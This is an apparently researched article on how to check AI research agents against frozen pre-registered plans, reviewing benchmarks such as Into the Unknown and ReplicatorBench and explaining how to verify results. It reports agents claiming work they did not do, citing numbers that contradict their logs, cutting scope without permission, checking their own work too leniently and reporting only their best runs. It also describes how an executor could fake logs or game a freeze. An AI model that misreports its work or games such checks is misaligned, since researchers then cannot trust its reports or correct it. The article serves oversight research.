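| Method | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted | Flawed controls accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONFIRM, Screen | 61% | 40% | 3% |
| CONFIRM, Replicate | 48% | 13% | 1% |
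| CONFIRM, Full | 48% | 13% | 0% |
| Fixed rule from an earlier system | 65% | 40% | 38% |
| Panel of three model reviewers | 48% | 13% | 23% |
| Single model as judge | 55% | 20% | 29% |
| Significance test alone | 52% | 13% | 28% |

The headline results, at most 3% of flawed controls accepted and up to 61% of supported claims recovered, both describe Screen at its best. Screen also accepted 40% of the claims that the literature does not support. Full accepted no controls at all, but on real claims its percentages were identical to those of the panel of model reviewers. (With only 15 unsupported claims, 13% means two claims, so these figures are rough.)

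Full's advantage therefore lies in the controls, mostly those with mismatched scanning sites. The four alternatives accepted between 79% and 100% of these. The model judges accepted them despite being told how strongly site was associated with the groups. Without the confound gate, Full would have accepted 24 percentage points more of the controls, but removing either the multiplicity gate or the stability gate alone would have changed nothing.

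This is good evidence for having code apply a rule that a model might find a reason to ignore. It is weaker evidence that the system would catch flaws in general, because the controls break the same rules that the gates check. It also provides little evidence about the effect of freezing the plans, because every method compared judged the same frozen plans.

The labels for the real claims are less certain than those for the controls. Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, assessed a fixed set of published evidence for each claim, and a third, Claude Opus 4.8, cast the deciding vote. Neuroimaging experts reviewed and finalised the labels. This produced 96 labels, of which 49 are provisional because the models agreed less. Another 221 of the 489 claims have no label because the models found no direct evidence on them, and these claims do not count in the results.

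In a larger set of claims that includes whole-brain patterns, Full, the strictest standard, withheld 30 of the 51 claims that the literature supports, and 26 of those 30 failed to replicate in the second dataset. Wei and colleagues conclude that the effects do not hold in these datasets under the frozen plans. Some of the published findings may well be false, but a real effect can also fail to replicate in a small sample. Dropping the replication gate would have recovered about four more of the 51 supported claims, but would also have accepted about five more of the 19 unsupported ones.

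Wei and colleagues used data they had set aside to rerun 65 of the claims that had passed. Only 16 met the Full standard a second time, although 41 passed the replication gate. The main reason was low statistical power, as 39 of the 65 reruns could not reliably detect the reference effect. "Withheld" therefore often means "not enough data". An alignment researcher who read it as "false" might dismiss a real sign that a model deceives its users.

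Because the model drafts the plan, freezing it holds the agent to its own choices, which may not match what the person who asked the question intended. When the system ran on its own, GPT-5.5 also proposed 250 of the 291 questions. Wei and colleagues checked before each run that the plan matched its question. In one batch of 362 records, a model marked 40 as ambiguous. People who delegate the drafting should at least read the plan before the freeze, while they can still change it freely.

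### Trial runs before the freeze

An executor could run the honesty study on Monday, see a fall of six points, and freeze a plan on Tuesday that predicts a fall of at least five. The plan, its hash and its timestamp would all be genuine. According to the documentation of *prereg*, a timestamp "bounds when something existed, never when work began".

To address the same problem, Vaccaro's template asks researchers for the history of earlier trials and for confirmation that they have not yet started collecting data. She accepts that a dishonest researcher can lie on the form but argues that a written statement makes lying riskier. That risk deters people with reputations to lose, but it is hard to see why it would deter an AI agent.

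A complete log of every run would be better. Yang and Shi's logs of their sessions with Claude models show that the first question about either test dataset came nine minutes after the first plan. They also searched 1,504 earlier sessions and found a dataset name in only two of them, both about an unrelated manuscript. But their sessions with a GPT model left no log.

A researcher can often log more of an AI executor's work than of a human colleague's, because every model call and training run may go through systems that she or her employer controls. The log has to be out of the executor's reach, or the executor could delete runs from it. Even then, the log covers only those systems, so it would not include a run on a rented machine or one that the researcher did herself at home.

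The researcher in the honesty study can also withhold the test data that a trial run would need. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, a lock on the 2026 prices checks the hash of the frozen files, and a log records every read of the data. She could lock her 1,000 test prompts in the same way until the plan is frozen. The agent could still train models before then, but it could not test them on those prompts. This works only if the prompts are not already public or in a folder the agent has seen.

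Someone also has to check that any software meant to enforce the freeze is switched on. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (Lu, 2026) describes a three-month research project that an autonomous agent carried out. The project had software that was supposed to block publication of any result without an earlier plan. When Lu checked, none of the project's settings files activated it, and there was no evidence that they ever had. The software would not have helped much anyway, since part of it read the "K" in "50K tokens" as kelvin, a unit of temperature. The plans did have dates in git, which Lu describes as a record rather than a means of blocking publication.

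### Several frozen plans

A researcher, or an agent, could freeze 20 plans and show only the one that succeeded. With the honesty study's decision rule and its 2.4% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false success in 20 independent studies would be

1 − 0.976²⁰ ≈ 0.38.

The successful plan would have a valid hash and an accurate timestamp. Because people can't work out a file's contents from its hash, nobody would know about the other 19 plans. The *prereg* tool refuses to freeze the same plan twice, but someone could still freeze a slightly different plan in another folder.

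The remedy is to register every plan in one place and report what happened to each. Lu's catalogue allows additions but not deletions, and lists 18 concluded studies, 17 of them negative. The paper describes only five in full, so without the catalogue readers would not know how many others there were. A catalogue in the project's own files still depends on someone entering every study.

A public registry such as the Open Science Framework, which *On “Confirmatory” Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* recommends for this purpose, is harder to tamper with, but it was designed for slower research. According to the reproducible-science documentation, a new registration becomes final after 48 hours unless an administrator approves it earlier, and canceling it before then deletes it. Yang and Shi wrote 11 of their 16 plans within a single day. At that speed, a researcher could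 register a plan, see the result and cancel the registration before it became final. She can rule this out by waiting for approval before the executor starts, but a registry cannot ensure that she registers every plan. A stricter version would have the computing system block any training run that does not name a registered plan, which would at least cover all the work on that system.

### Answers in the training data

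A program can withhold a dataset from an agent until the plan is frozen, but the underlying model still has what it learned in training. The model that drafts a CONFIRM plan about the hippocampus was very likely trained on papers about that question, perhaps including some that used the same scans.

If the model has already learned something from the data that will test its prediction, the plan is partly recall, even though it looks like a forecast. Knowing the earlier literature is not a problem in itself, since human researchers are supposed to read it before they make a prediction.

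Yang and Shi's results suggest this could matter a good deal. They asked models for claims about how design choices affect the accuracy of neural networks, and checked each claim against complete public tables of results. On one set of tables from 2020, a randomly chosen claim would be true 11% of the time. Claims from three models that had run no experiments were true between 69% and 86% of the time. The models may have remembered the tables or papers about them, or they may understand neural networks well, but the success rate alone is not enough to tell which.

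New data are the obvious remedy. The 2026 prices in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* work for any model whose training ended before 2026, if it cannot search the web. New data are easy to get in the honesty study, because its ten models do not exist until the executor trains them and the researcher can write new prompts. But if her prompts closely resemble published ones, a model may still recognise the type of test. In brain imaging, getting new data may require recruiting and scanning hundreds of people, which takes far longer than anything the agent does.

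## Whether AI agents carry out the plan they are given

Once the researcher has frozen the plan, the executor has to follow it, which in the honesty study means training ten models, giving each one 1,000 prompts and reporting the results accurately. In a demanding 2026 test, most agent-written papers did not match their code. The newest models came much closer to meeting the requirements than models only a few months older.

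### Nine agents on 15 open problems

*Into the Unknown*, the benchmark for which Lee and colleagues wrote the task specifications described earlier, tests whether agents carry out the plan they are given. Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems and submitted a paper, code and logs for each problem, 135 submissions in total. They had internet access and no time limit, and six of the problems came with eight high-end graphics processors. Whenever an agent stopped, Lee and colleagues restarted it and had it judge whether its submission was complete, for up to five rounds. Runs averaged about 14 hours.

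The grading uses two rubrics. The integrity rubric covers anything that would make a submission untrustworthy regardless of its findings, such as a number in the paper that contradicts the logs. The other rubric covers the required files and the scientist's conditions for success. The agents' task specification stated every condition. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that was also one of the nine agents, graded each submission four times. An item passed only if at least three of the four gradings agreed.

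None of the 135 submissions passed every item, and 114 failed at least one item on the integrity rubric. Only one included everything the specification required, and none met all of the scientist's conditions for success.

| Agent | Integrity items passed | Other items passed | Submissions that passed every integrity item (of 15) | Submissions that claimed work not done (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
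| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 84% | 11 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 75% | 6 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 80% | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 67% | 71% | 0 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65% | 60% | 0 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 52% | 0 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60% | 67% | 0 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 57% | 53% | 0 | 12 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 44% | 0 | 11 |

The rule that a submission must pass every item explains some of the zeros. Suppose a rubric had 20 items and an agent passed each one independently (both are simplifications). An agent that passes 84% of items would then pass all 20 with probability

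0.84²⁰ ≈ 0.03,

while one that passes 98% would do so with probability 0.67. So an agent can do most of what a specification requires and still almost never produce a perfect submission.

Lee and colleagues also report results under a looser standard, which requires passing only 90% of the items. GPT-6 Astra then passes the integrity check on 13 of its 15 submissions, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 pass on nine each. The other six agents, which failed about a third or more of the integrity items, still pass on none. The strict rule therefore lowers only the best three agents' results, but by a good deal.

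A researcher checking work against a plan would need the strict rule for items the result depends on, but could be more forgiving about the rest. In the honesty study, an executor that quietly drops one of the ten models has ruined the comparison, while one that forgets to save a settings file may have left the result intact.

### What was wrong with the submissions

The three most common integrity failures were a mismatch between the paper and its code (90 submissions), reported numbers that contradicted the evidence (85) and claims of work that the agent had not done (68). Many submissions had more than one of these. Another 23 used held-out data during development, which in the honesty study would mean tuning on the 1,000 test prompts.

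Failures on the other rubric were even more common. The required files or records were inadequate in 128 submissions, while 120 did not meet the method or protocol requirements and 83 missed the scientific targets.

More submissions failed over records than over science, which is odd because records are usually the easy part. Lee and colleagues give three examples of the records required: a timestamped plan file written before the evaluation runs, training logs for each seed, and a record of attempted work. They don't say how many submissions lacked the plan file. A person checking the work needs all three, and an agent that has really done the experiments can produce them with almost no extra work. But it has to do so at the right time, because it can't honestly backdate a plan file once the runs are over.

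*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) went through the published gradings of the 114 submissions item by item. Most failures were on items that compare the paper with the work behind it. The submissions almost never failed items designed to catch obvious cheating, such as typing in a result by hand and presenting it as computed. Lee and colleagues describe the submissions as "not honest", but this pattern points to less deceit than that phrase suggests.

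They also labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 of the submissions by hand. About four in five of the numbers without proper support did appear in the agent's files, but came from a different experiment, metric or run. In the honesty study, an equivalent error would be reporting a deception rate of 24% for the whole honesty arm when 24% was the rate for one seed. This misleads the reader, as an invented number would, but a researcher who only searches the files for "24%" will find it and wrongly conclude that the claim is sound.

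The figure of 114 is also uncertain. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 submissions with a model from another company, twice as many passed the integrity check.

### What the agents did during the runs

To find out why the submissions fell short, Lee and colleagues inspected 64 runs. They drew these from 105 of the 135 runs, and their list of inspected runs includes none by GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Opus 5 first searched the logs for three behaviours the researchers had chosen in advance. Three of the researchers then checked all 192 labels, agreed at once on 156, and settled the other 36 by discussion.

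In 58 of the 64 runs, the agent treated a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement (lenient self-checking). In 34, it noticed that it had not met a requirement but wrote down the shortfall or carried on instead of fixing it (insufficient backtracking). In 21, it reduced the scope of the work without permission, for instance by running fewer experiments or choosing an easier comparison.

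Counting the labels by agent gives the following:

| Agent | Runs inspected | Lenient self-checking | Insufficient backtracking | Reduced scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 14 | 14 | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11 | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

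GPT-5.6 Sol produced all six runs without lenient self-checking and was the only one of these seven agents to pass the integrity check on any submission. This fits the idea that lenient self-checking causes many of the integrity failures, but seven agents are too few to show it.

Agents can be too lenient when they check their own work. On a chemistry problem, Claude Opus 4.8 declared its paper "verified end to end". More than 500 steps later, it discovered that a table meant to describe its 27 features listed only 17. It had run many checks in between, but they looked for things that a text search can find, such as compilation errors and leftover placeholders. When it read the paper through, it found nine substantive errors that the searches had missed. Claude Fable 5 made a related mistake when it built a checker from its own list of scheduled runs, so the checker could not detect runs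 that the agent had forgotten to schedule.

Reducing the scope is sometimes reasonable. In another problem, the specification required ten runs of each method with different seeds. One baseline took its measurements on a fixed grid and would give the same answer every time, so Claude Opus 4.8 ran it once. A scientist would probably have approved that change. But the agent then falsely wrote in its log that every method, including the grid, had ten seeds, when it could have explained the change in one sentence.

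Insufficient backtracking is harder to interpret, because a frozen plan requires some of it. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol developed a method that beat the baseline on one split of the data but lost to it on the full dataset. The method also missed its data-efficiency target and did worse on three further metals. After many attempts to improve it, the agent wrote a paper that reported these outcomes. Lee and colleagues reasonably count this as a fault, because the task was to find a method that reached the target. The same behaviour would be correct in the honesty study, where the executor has to report a fall of 4.4 points and not adjust the training until it finds 5.

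In other cases, the executor should go back and fix a problem before continuing. In the chemistry run, Claude Opus 4.8 failed to reproduce the original model's accuracy, disclosed the failure and built its analysis on the weaker version anyway. A comparison means little if its baseline does not work. A plan should therefore state which problems the executor has to fix before it continues (a baseline that doesn't reach its known accuracy, a judge model that returns blank labels) and which results it has to accept.

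### Agents that register their own plan

*Into the Unknown* required agents to record some choices in advance, but other people supplied most of each specification. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) had agents write and register the whole plan themselves. The benchmark concerns replication, which means testing a published claim again on new data. It contains 39 social and behavioural science studies that human researchers had already tried to replicate. Those researchers had registered their plans first, and 20 of the claims met their criteria while 19 did not.

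The agent starts with the original paper and the claim to test. It extracts the study's details and searches the web for suitable new data. It then writes a pre-registration with 30 separately graded parts, covering the hypothesis, data, method and analysis steps. Finally, it writes or adapts the code, runs it, and decides whether the result meets the criteria. The benchmark supplies the data for the later stages so that a failed search doesn't affect them. Even the best models found all the required data in only about 16% of searches.

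Running the code went much better. GPT-5 and an older OpenAI model, o3, both scored about 95 out of 100 for execution. But GPT-5 agreed with the human researchers' verdict on only 30 of the 39 claims, and o3 on 26. GPT-5-mini agreed on 19, one fewer than it would have managed by declaring every replication a success. (The human verdicts may not all be right, so some of the disagreements may not be the agent's mistake.)

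One reason for the gap is that the execution score comes from ten checkpoints, which mostly concern whether the software is set up properly, the code runs and the agent documents its output. An agent can do well on these while running a different analysis from the one it registered. The agent itself compares its work with the plan later, by looking through its logs. The Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026) lists adherence to the registered plan as something the benchmark assesses, but the main results report it only as part of a broader score for interpretation. Nguyen and colleagues name deviations from the plan, misread results and small differences in implementation as sources of wrong verdicts, but don't say how much each contributes.

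They also tested the seemingly harmless deviation of translating the original analysis code into Python. Language models tend to handle Python best, but many of the analyses were written in other languages. Requiring the agents to translate the code made more of the runs finish but did not reliably improve the verdicts, because a translation can change the numbers. The honesty plan leaves the choice of software libraries to the executor, which is another reason to test the code on made-up answers.

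When GPT-5 had to work without the human-written code, its plans scored higher, apparently because it spent more time exploring the data. But its verdicts agreed less often with the human ones, so the higher-scoring plans did not make up for the extra difficulty of carrying them out.

GPT-5, the newest model in these tests, is more than a year old. The Center for Open Science announced in June 2026 that the benchmark had joined the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a system developed at Princeton for testing agents, so results for current models may follow.

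### What happens without a design

For comparison, *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a research question but withheld the experimental design. The questions came from 30 published papers on the behaviour of language models. The agents had to design and run an experiment and draw a conclusion, which the benchmark compared with the published findings. The best agent scored 46.7 out of 100 on a measure that combines how many of its claims were right with how many of the paper's findings it recovered. Most of the runs date from August 2025.

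Wang and colleagues sorted the errors into four stages: planning the research, implementing it, running the experiment and forming the conclusion. Most arose in planning or forming the conclusion. For example, one paper tested whether a language model's medical predictions depend on the patient's race. The original researchers first removed every indication of race from the clinical notes, then added back only a label. All the agents skipped the first step and added labels to notes that still contained other clues to the patient's race, so they had no clean baseline. Agents did much better where the procedure was largely fixed in advance, with scores of up to 91.7.

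This is encouraging for human-written plans. Such a plan supplies the design, and its decision rule supplies much of the conclusion, so the agent would be left with the two stages where it made fewer errors. But Wang and colleagues assigned each error to the stage where it first arose, so if an agent chose the wrong experiment, we can learn little from their classification about whether it would have carried out the right one. In *Into the Unknown*, many failures in execution and reporting occurred despite detailed specifications.

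The main source of failure also depends on the type of experiment. It was planning in the lighter problems, but implementation and execution in a small additional set that needed more computing, such as studies of how neural networks train. The honesty study, with its ten training runs, resembles that additional set more than the lighter problems.

### When the agent can't do the work

An agent may depart from a plan because it cannot do the work or because it loses track of the instructions during a long run, or it may misreport what it did. The finished submission can look the same in all three cases. If the honesty report describes ten models and the files contain seven, the other three may have crashed, the agent may have forgotten that the plan called for ten, or it may have known there were seven and written "ten" anyway. To prevent a repeat, a researcher needs to know which of these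 happened.

When agents failed to carry out a plan, the obvious explanation used to be that they couldn't. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 461 tasks from 51 AI papers, each with a research question, an outline of the method and some starter code. With a limit of 40 minutes per task, the best agent got the design, implementation and conclusion right, with code that ran, in only 0.5% of the experiments. Many agents left out essential parts of the implementation or could not get the software environment to work. Some produced plausible answers without running the experiment.

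Agents have since become much better at basic engineering. Nguyen and colleagues report that GPT-5 and o3 had nearly 80% fewer environment and set-up crashes than GPT-4o. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* found its agents capable of all the engineering in two real projects. Failure to install the right software is no longer the main concern, although these studies use different tasks from *EXP-Bench* and so don't show what a current agent would score on it.

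Some of the 83 submissions that missed their scientific targets in *Into the Unknown* may have failed because the agents weren't good enough. It is hard to tell how many, because nobody had published a solution to these problems and some of the targets may have been out of reach for anyone. A plan that tests a hypothesis avoids part of this ambiguity, because an agent can carry it out successfully whether or not the result supports the hypothesis.

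When an agent is unable to carry out a plan, the natural remedies are to use a more capable model and to try a small piece of the work first. Before freezing the honesty plan, the researcher could have the agent train one throwaway model and label its answers to 20 development prompts. If the agent can't do that, she will have lost an afternoon but won't have used any of her test data.

### When the agent loses the instructions

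Some agents clearly forget their instructions, though this is harder to show. In the run where Claude Opus 4.8 miscounted its seeds, the agent wrote after more than 1,500 steps that it had abandoned one part of its pre-registered method. A few steps later it corrected itself, writing "I misremembered". The pre-registration had specified the method it was using all along. The agent had been about to report a deviation from a plan that it had followed. The opposite error, in which an agent believes it has followed a plan that it has forgotten, would be easier to miss.

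Agents also seem to leave out some records because they forget. During hours of debugging, an agent may forget its instructions about logs and plan files and remember them only at the end, when it is too late. But Lee and colleagues found no sign that an agent did worse on problems where it worked longer or took more steps, as it probably would have if forgetting were the main cause. This is weak evidence, because the time an agent takes also depends on how hard the problem is and how thoroughly it works.

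None of these studies isolates the effect of forgetting. That would take an experiment in which agents carry out the same plan with and without reminders, or in one long run and several short ones. Such an experiment would need few resources by the standards of this research and would be quite useful.

Restarting the agent and asking whether it has finished is clearly not enough, because Lee and colleagues did that and 128 submissions still had inadequate records. The agent was judging its work by its own idea of what the task required. Reminders taken directly from the frozen plan would probably work better. In the honesty study, a short program could list all ten runs from the plan and block the analysis until each one has a log and 1,000 answers. The researcher could also divide the work among several agents, each starting afresh with the plan and only one stage to complete.

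### When the report does not match the work

Newer models do seem to misreport their work much less often. In *Into the Unknown*, Claude Opus 5 claimed work it had not done in 11 of its 15 submissions, and its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, did so in two. Opus 5 reported numbers that contradicted the evidence in 14 submissions, and Opus 5.5 did so in five. OpenAI's models also improved. GPT-5.6 Sol made four false claims of completed work and GPT-6 Astra made one, while submissions with numbers that contradicted the evidence fell from three to none.

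The improvement has not been steady, since Claude Opus 5 did slightly worse on integrity than the older Opus 4.8. GPT-6 Astra also graded its own submissions, which could have inflated its scores. Alfaqeeh and colleagues eased this concern somewhat by regrading with a second judge, which was more lenient overall but ranked the companies' models in the same order.

Stricter scaffolds can help too. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, an agent in a 2025 study called EviBound claimed success on all eight of its tasks when it had only a prompt to guide it, and none of the claims could be verified. Once the software itself required verification, the agent's claims matched the evidence. Eight tasks are very few, but the result fits another case in which the system did not rely on an agent's own word. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*,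 a lead agent with instructions to double-check its subagents caught all five of the false reports that the researchers found.

Checks of this kind work less well against selective reporting. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a 2026 evaluation, InnovationEval, in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show that they were aware of it. Every number in such a report can be traced to a real run, so a checker can detect the selection only if the plan fixed the number of runs.

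Agents don't always pick the flattering result. In the two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, they started with more marketable claims but dropped them in favour of negative results, which surprised the researchers. A researcher can't predict whether an agent will favour flattering results, but she can keep it from misreporting the most important numbers. The frozen code that applies the decision rule could also insert the deception rates in the report, so that the agent couldn't attach a number to the wrong arm. But the code wouldn't check whether the table of labels was genuine. If the agent had trained only seven models and copied three sets of answers to make up the rest, the code would correctly calculate averages from false data, and only the training logs could show that three models were never trained.

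## Checking the finished work against the plan

Suppose the executor has finished the honesty study, and the ten models gave deceptive answers at these rates:

| Seed | Without honesty training | With honesty training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 23% |
| 2 | 31% | 24% |
| 3 | 29% | 24% |
| 4 | 30% | 24% |
| 5 | 30% | 32% |

The executor reports mean rates of 30% and 23.75%, a fall of 6.25 percentage points, and concludes that the result supports the claim. In a footnote, it mentions that it left out one "unstable" run. With all ten runs, the honesty mean is 25.4% and the fall is 4.6 points, which is below the threshold of 5.

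Someone who reads only the report will probably believe it, because the arithmetic is correct and leaving out an unstable run sounds like good practice. The researcher can find the problem by looking for each item of the plan in the execution record.

### The check on the honesty study

She first lists the ten runs the plan requires, one for each combination of arm and seed, and looks for them in the logs. Each log should show that training reached the last step, and each run should have 1,000 labelled answers. All ten runs are complete, including the one the executor left out. The plan allows the executor to exclude a run only if the process ends before the last training step, so leaving this one out is a deviation, whatever the executor meant by "unstable".

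Next, she recomputes every number in the report from the labelled answers. She has to compute the quantity the plan defines, which is an average over all the runs in each arm. If she only checks whether 23.75% can be derived from the data, it will pass, because it is the correct average of four real runs.

She then compares the settings of each run with the plan: the starting model, the training data, the number of training steps, the temperature, the wording of the prompts and the version of the model that labels the answers. A mistake in the settings can make the comparison unfair even if every number in the report is correct. For example, if the executor had trained the baseline models for half as many steps, all the rates would still match the answers. The settings that the software recorded as it ran are the safest to use, because an executor can override a settings file when it launches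 a run.

The fourth step is to run the frozen code for the decision rule on all ten sets of labels. The code returns "not supported".

Finally, she lists everything the executor did that the plan does not mention. To do this she has to start from the record and check every training run, every script and every time the executor opened the test prompts against the plan. She might find a sixth honesty model that the report leaves out, or a test on the 1,000 prompts that was run before the executor chose a learning rate. Anything that is not on the plan's list of free choices is a deviation.

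In this case she finds one deviation. The executor disclosed it, but it reverses the conclusion. The corrected report should say that the study did not support the claim. It can still include the four-run average, labelled as exploratory.

She should also look into the last run. Its rate of 32% is higher than any model's without honesty training, so the training may occasionally backfire, and a safety researcher might care about that more than about the average. The run isn't statistically strange, because the rates for the five models with honesty training have a standard deviation of 3.7 points, close to the 4 points used earlier to calculate how many seeds the study needed.

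### What code can check and what it can't

An ordinary program can do most of the work of checking a finished experiment against its plan, because most of it needs no judgment. A language model can act as an automated judge for some questions that require understanding prose or code, and a few questions need someone who understands the science.

| Question | Who or what can answer it |
|---|---|
| Do the logs contain all ten runs, each trained to the last step? | Code |
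| Do the reported rates match the answers from every planned run? | Code |
| Do the recorded settings match the plan? | Code |
| Is the fall at least 5 points? | Code |
| Are any of the answer files copies of each other? | Code |
| Does the training program do what the plan describes in words? | Automated judge |
| Does the report mention every deviation and describe it accurately? | Automated judge |
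| Did both arms really get the same tuning effort? | Automated judge, then an expert |
| Did something go wrong in the "unstable" run that makes its result meaningless? | Expert |
| How much does a deviation weaken the conclusion? | Expert |

Cummins, Clarke and colleagues (2026) explain in *RegCheck* why it is a bad idea to give an automated judge the plan and the report and ask whether they agree. A language model writes its answers one after another, so a mistake about the hypotheses can influence its answer about the analysis. Small changes in the request can also have large effects. *RegCheck* cites a finding by Sclar and colleagues that including or omitting a colon in the required output format could change a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

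Their own tool, RegCheck, compares a pre-registration with the resulting paper in smaller steps. The user chooses what to compare, such as the sample size or the exclusion rules. The software finds the relevant passages in both documents, and a language model then judges whether they are consistent. The user sees the passages word for word and can check the verdict without rereading both documents. A judge in the honesty study could work the same way, answering one question at a time and supporting each answer with a quotation.

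RegCheck compares two documents, which would be enough to catch the executor's footnote. But if the executor had averaged four runs and reported the planned five, the report would match the plan, and only the record of the runs would show the error. Mismatches between papers and their code were the most common integrity failure in *Into the Unknown*, so a check on an AI agent's work has to include the code and the logs. Cummins and colleagues suggest that RegCheck's workflow could also compare a paper's description of an analysis with the code.

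The record could also be false. An executor that copies answers to cover for a model it never trained could write a fake log as well, unless the logging system is out of its reach. The researcher can test this by retraining a few models herself, chosen at random, and comparing the rates. Suppose the executor faked three of the ten runs. Retraining one would expose the fraud with probability 0.3, and retraining two would do so with probability

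1 − (7/10 × 6/9) ≈ 0.53.

This is expensive, and the rates may not match exactly because of small differences between computers. It is probably worth doing only when a lot depends on the result.

### The checker has to come from the plan

In one of its runs in *Into the Unknown*, Claude Fable 5 wrote a completeness checker that missed four experiments. According to Lee and colleagues, the agent had planned to test four families of mathematical functions with a parameter set to 6 and to 7, but the program that launched the experiments included these families only at 7. The agent then built the checker from the launcher's list of runs, so the checker reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete. The agent kept relying on this result in later reviews.

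The checker counted correctly, but it compared the completed runs with the scheduled runs instead of the planned runs. The same mistake could easily happen in the honesty study. In Python, "range(1, 5)" stops at 4, although it looks as though it covers seeds 1 to 5. A launcher with this error would train eight models, and a checker that used the launcher's list would report eight out of eight.

Whoever writes the checker must work directly from the plan and use nothing that the executor wrote. The researcher can write the checker herself or give the job to a second model that sees only the plan. It is best to do this before the executor starts, so that she can freeze the checker along with the plan. She can also test it on made-up records with deliberate faults, such as a missing run, a file with 999 answers or an average that leaves out a completed run. She can let the executor run the finished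 checker, to help it catch honest mistakes early, but not edit it.

Agents that review other agents' reports can miss mistakes in a similar way. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reviewer agent often sees the same evidence as the agent that wrote the report. The reviewer can then confirm that the report is consistent with itself, but it will miss a mistake in the shared evidence. The paper describes a case from an independent evaluation of The AI Scientist, Sakana's automated research system. The plan was to test several values of a setting, but after some revisions the code effectively tested only one, and the write-up still described the full test.

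### Tracing each claim to its evidence

Rasheed and colleagues want every key claim in an agent's report to link to the specific evidence for it, which they call claim-level auditability. Ordinary logs record what a system ran but not why a particular claim is correct, so a reader has to work that out from the files. They would store the links in a form that software can search and include evidence against a claim as well as for it. They propose four measures of how well a report meets this standard: provenance coverage, provenance soundness, contradiction transparency and audit effort.

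Links to contrary evidence would be especially useful in the honesty study. The 23.75% figure comes from four real runs, so an ordinary link to those runs would make the executor's report look more trustworthy. A link from the claim to the run at 32% would show the reader that something was missing.

Tracing also can't establish that a number is relevant to the question being tested. In another case from The AI Scientist, the stated goal was to reduce the resources needed to train a neural network while keeping its accuracy. Both accuracy and resource use went up, and the system presented this as improved efficiency. Its main evidence was the accuracy figures, which may have been fully traceable. A plan with a decision rule about resource use would have exposed the problem at once.

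*Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) describes a simpler system that blocks claims that lack evidence. Before a task runs, the agents must agree on a contract that names the files and any measurements the task must produce. An approval gate rejects contracts with missing fields or placeholders. After the run, a verification gate looks up the run in MLflow, a program that records machine-learning experiments, and checks that it finished and that the files exist. A claim that fails this check does not reach the report.

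On the eight test tasks mentioned earlier, an agent with only the verification gate still failed verification on two. With both gates, seven tasks passed, the approval gate blocked the other, and running time rose by about 8%. The version with no gates didn't have to log its work in MLflow, so some of its eight unverified claims may have been true.

EviBound mostly checks that evidence exists. The executor's report in the honesty study would probably pass, since every run finished and every file is there. If a measurement falls outside the range in the contract, EviBound sends the task back for "contract refinement". That makes sense when the range is a basic sanity check, such as a loss between 0 and 5. It would be dangerous if someone entered the decision rule as a range, with a fall of at least 5 points. A fall of 4.6 would then lead the agents to revise the contract, which freezing the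 plan is supposed to prevent.

### How reliable automated judges are

PaperBench, an older benchmark in which agents replicate published machine-learning papers, already used long lists of small questions to check research projects. Its grading rubrics were developed with the papers' authors. Lee and colleagues took their rubric format from PaperBench and also tested how reliable their own automated judge was.

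One test measured consistency. Two models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each graded the same 52 submissions four times.

| All four gradings agreed on | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The rating of an integrity item | 88% | 93% |
| Whether the submission passed the integrity check | 87% | 69% |
| The overall grade | 87% | 58% |

Claude Opus 5.5 was more consistent than GPT-6 Astra on single items but less consistent on whole submissions. Under the strict pass rule, a change in one item's rating can reverse the verdict, and Lee and colleagues think Claude Opus 5.5's rating changes fell more often on such decisive items. They chose GPT-6 Astra as their judge because its overall verdicts were more consistent.

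Even so, GPT-6 Astra's four gradings disagreed on about one integrity item in eight. A majority vote hides these disagreements, although they are a fairly good guide to where a person should look. Consistent gradings can also be uninformative. All four agreed on whether each of the 52 submissions was both honest and complete, but GPT-6 Astra had passed none of them.

The other test compared the judge with human experts. Lee and colleagues sent the original papers' authors three anonymous follow-ups each, written by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The judge agreed with all 41 of the experts' judgments on whether a paper had achieved its goal. The experts also listed major weaknesses, as if they were reviewing for a journal. The rubrics covered 94% of these, and the judge agreed with the expert on 83% of the ones covered. On general scientific quality, coverage fell to 75% and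 agreement to 64%.

These results support having judges answer specific questions and experts assess the science. They are weaker evidence about conformance checks, because none of the three questions put to the experts was about whether the numbers in a paper matched its logs. The comparison also started from the experts' criticisms, so it does not show how often the judge reported a fault that wasn't there.

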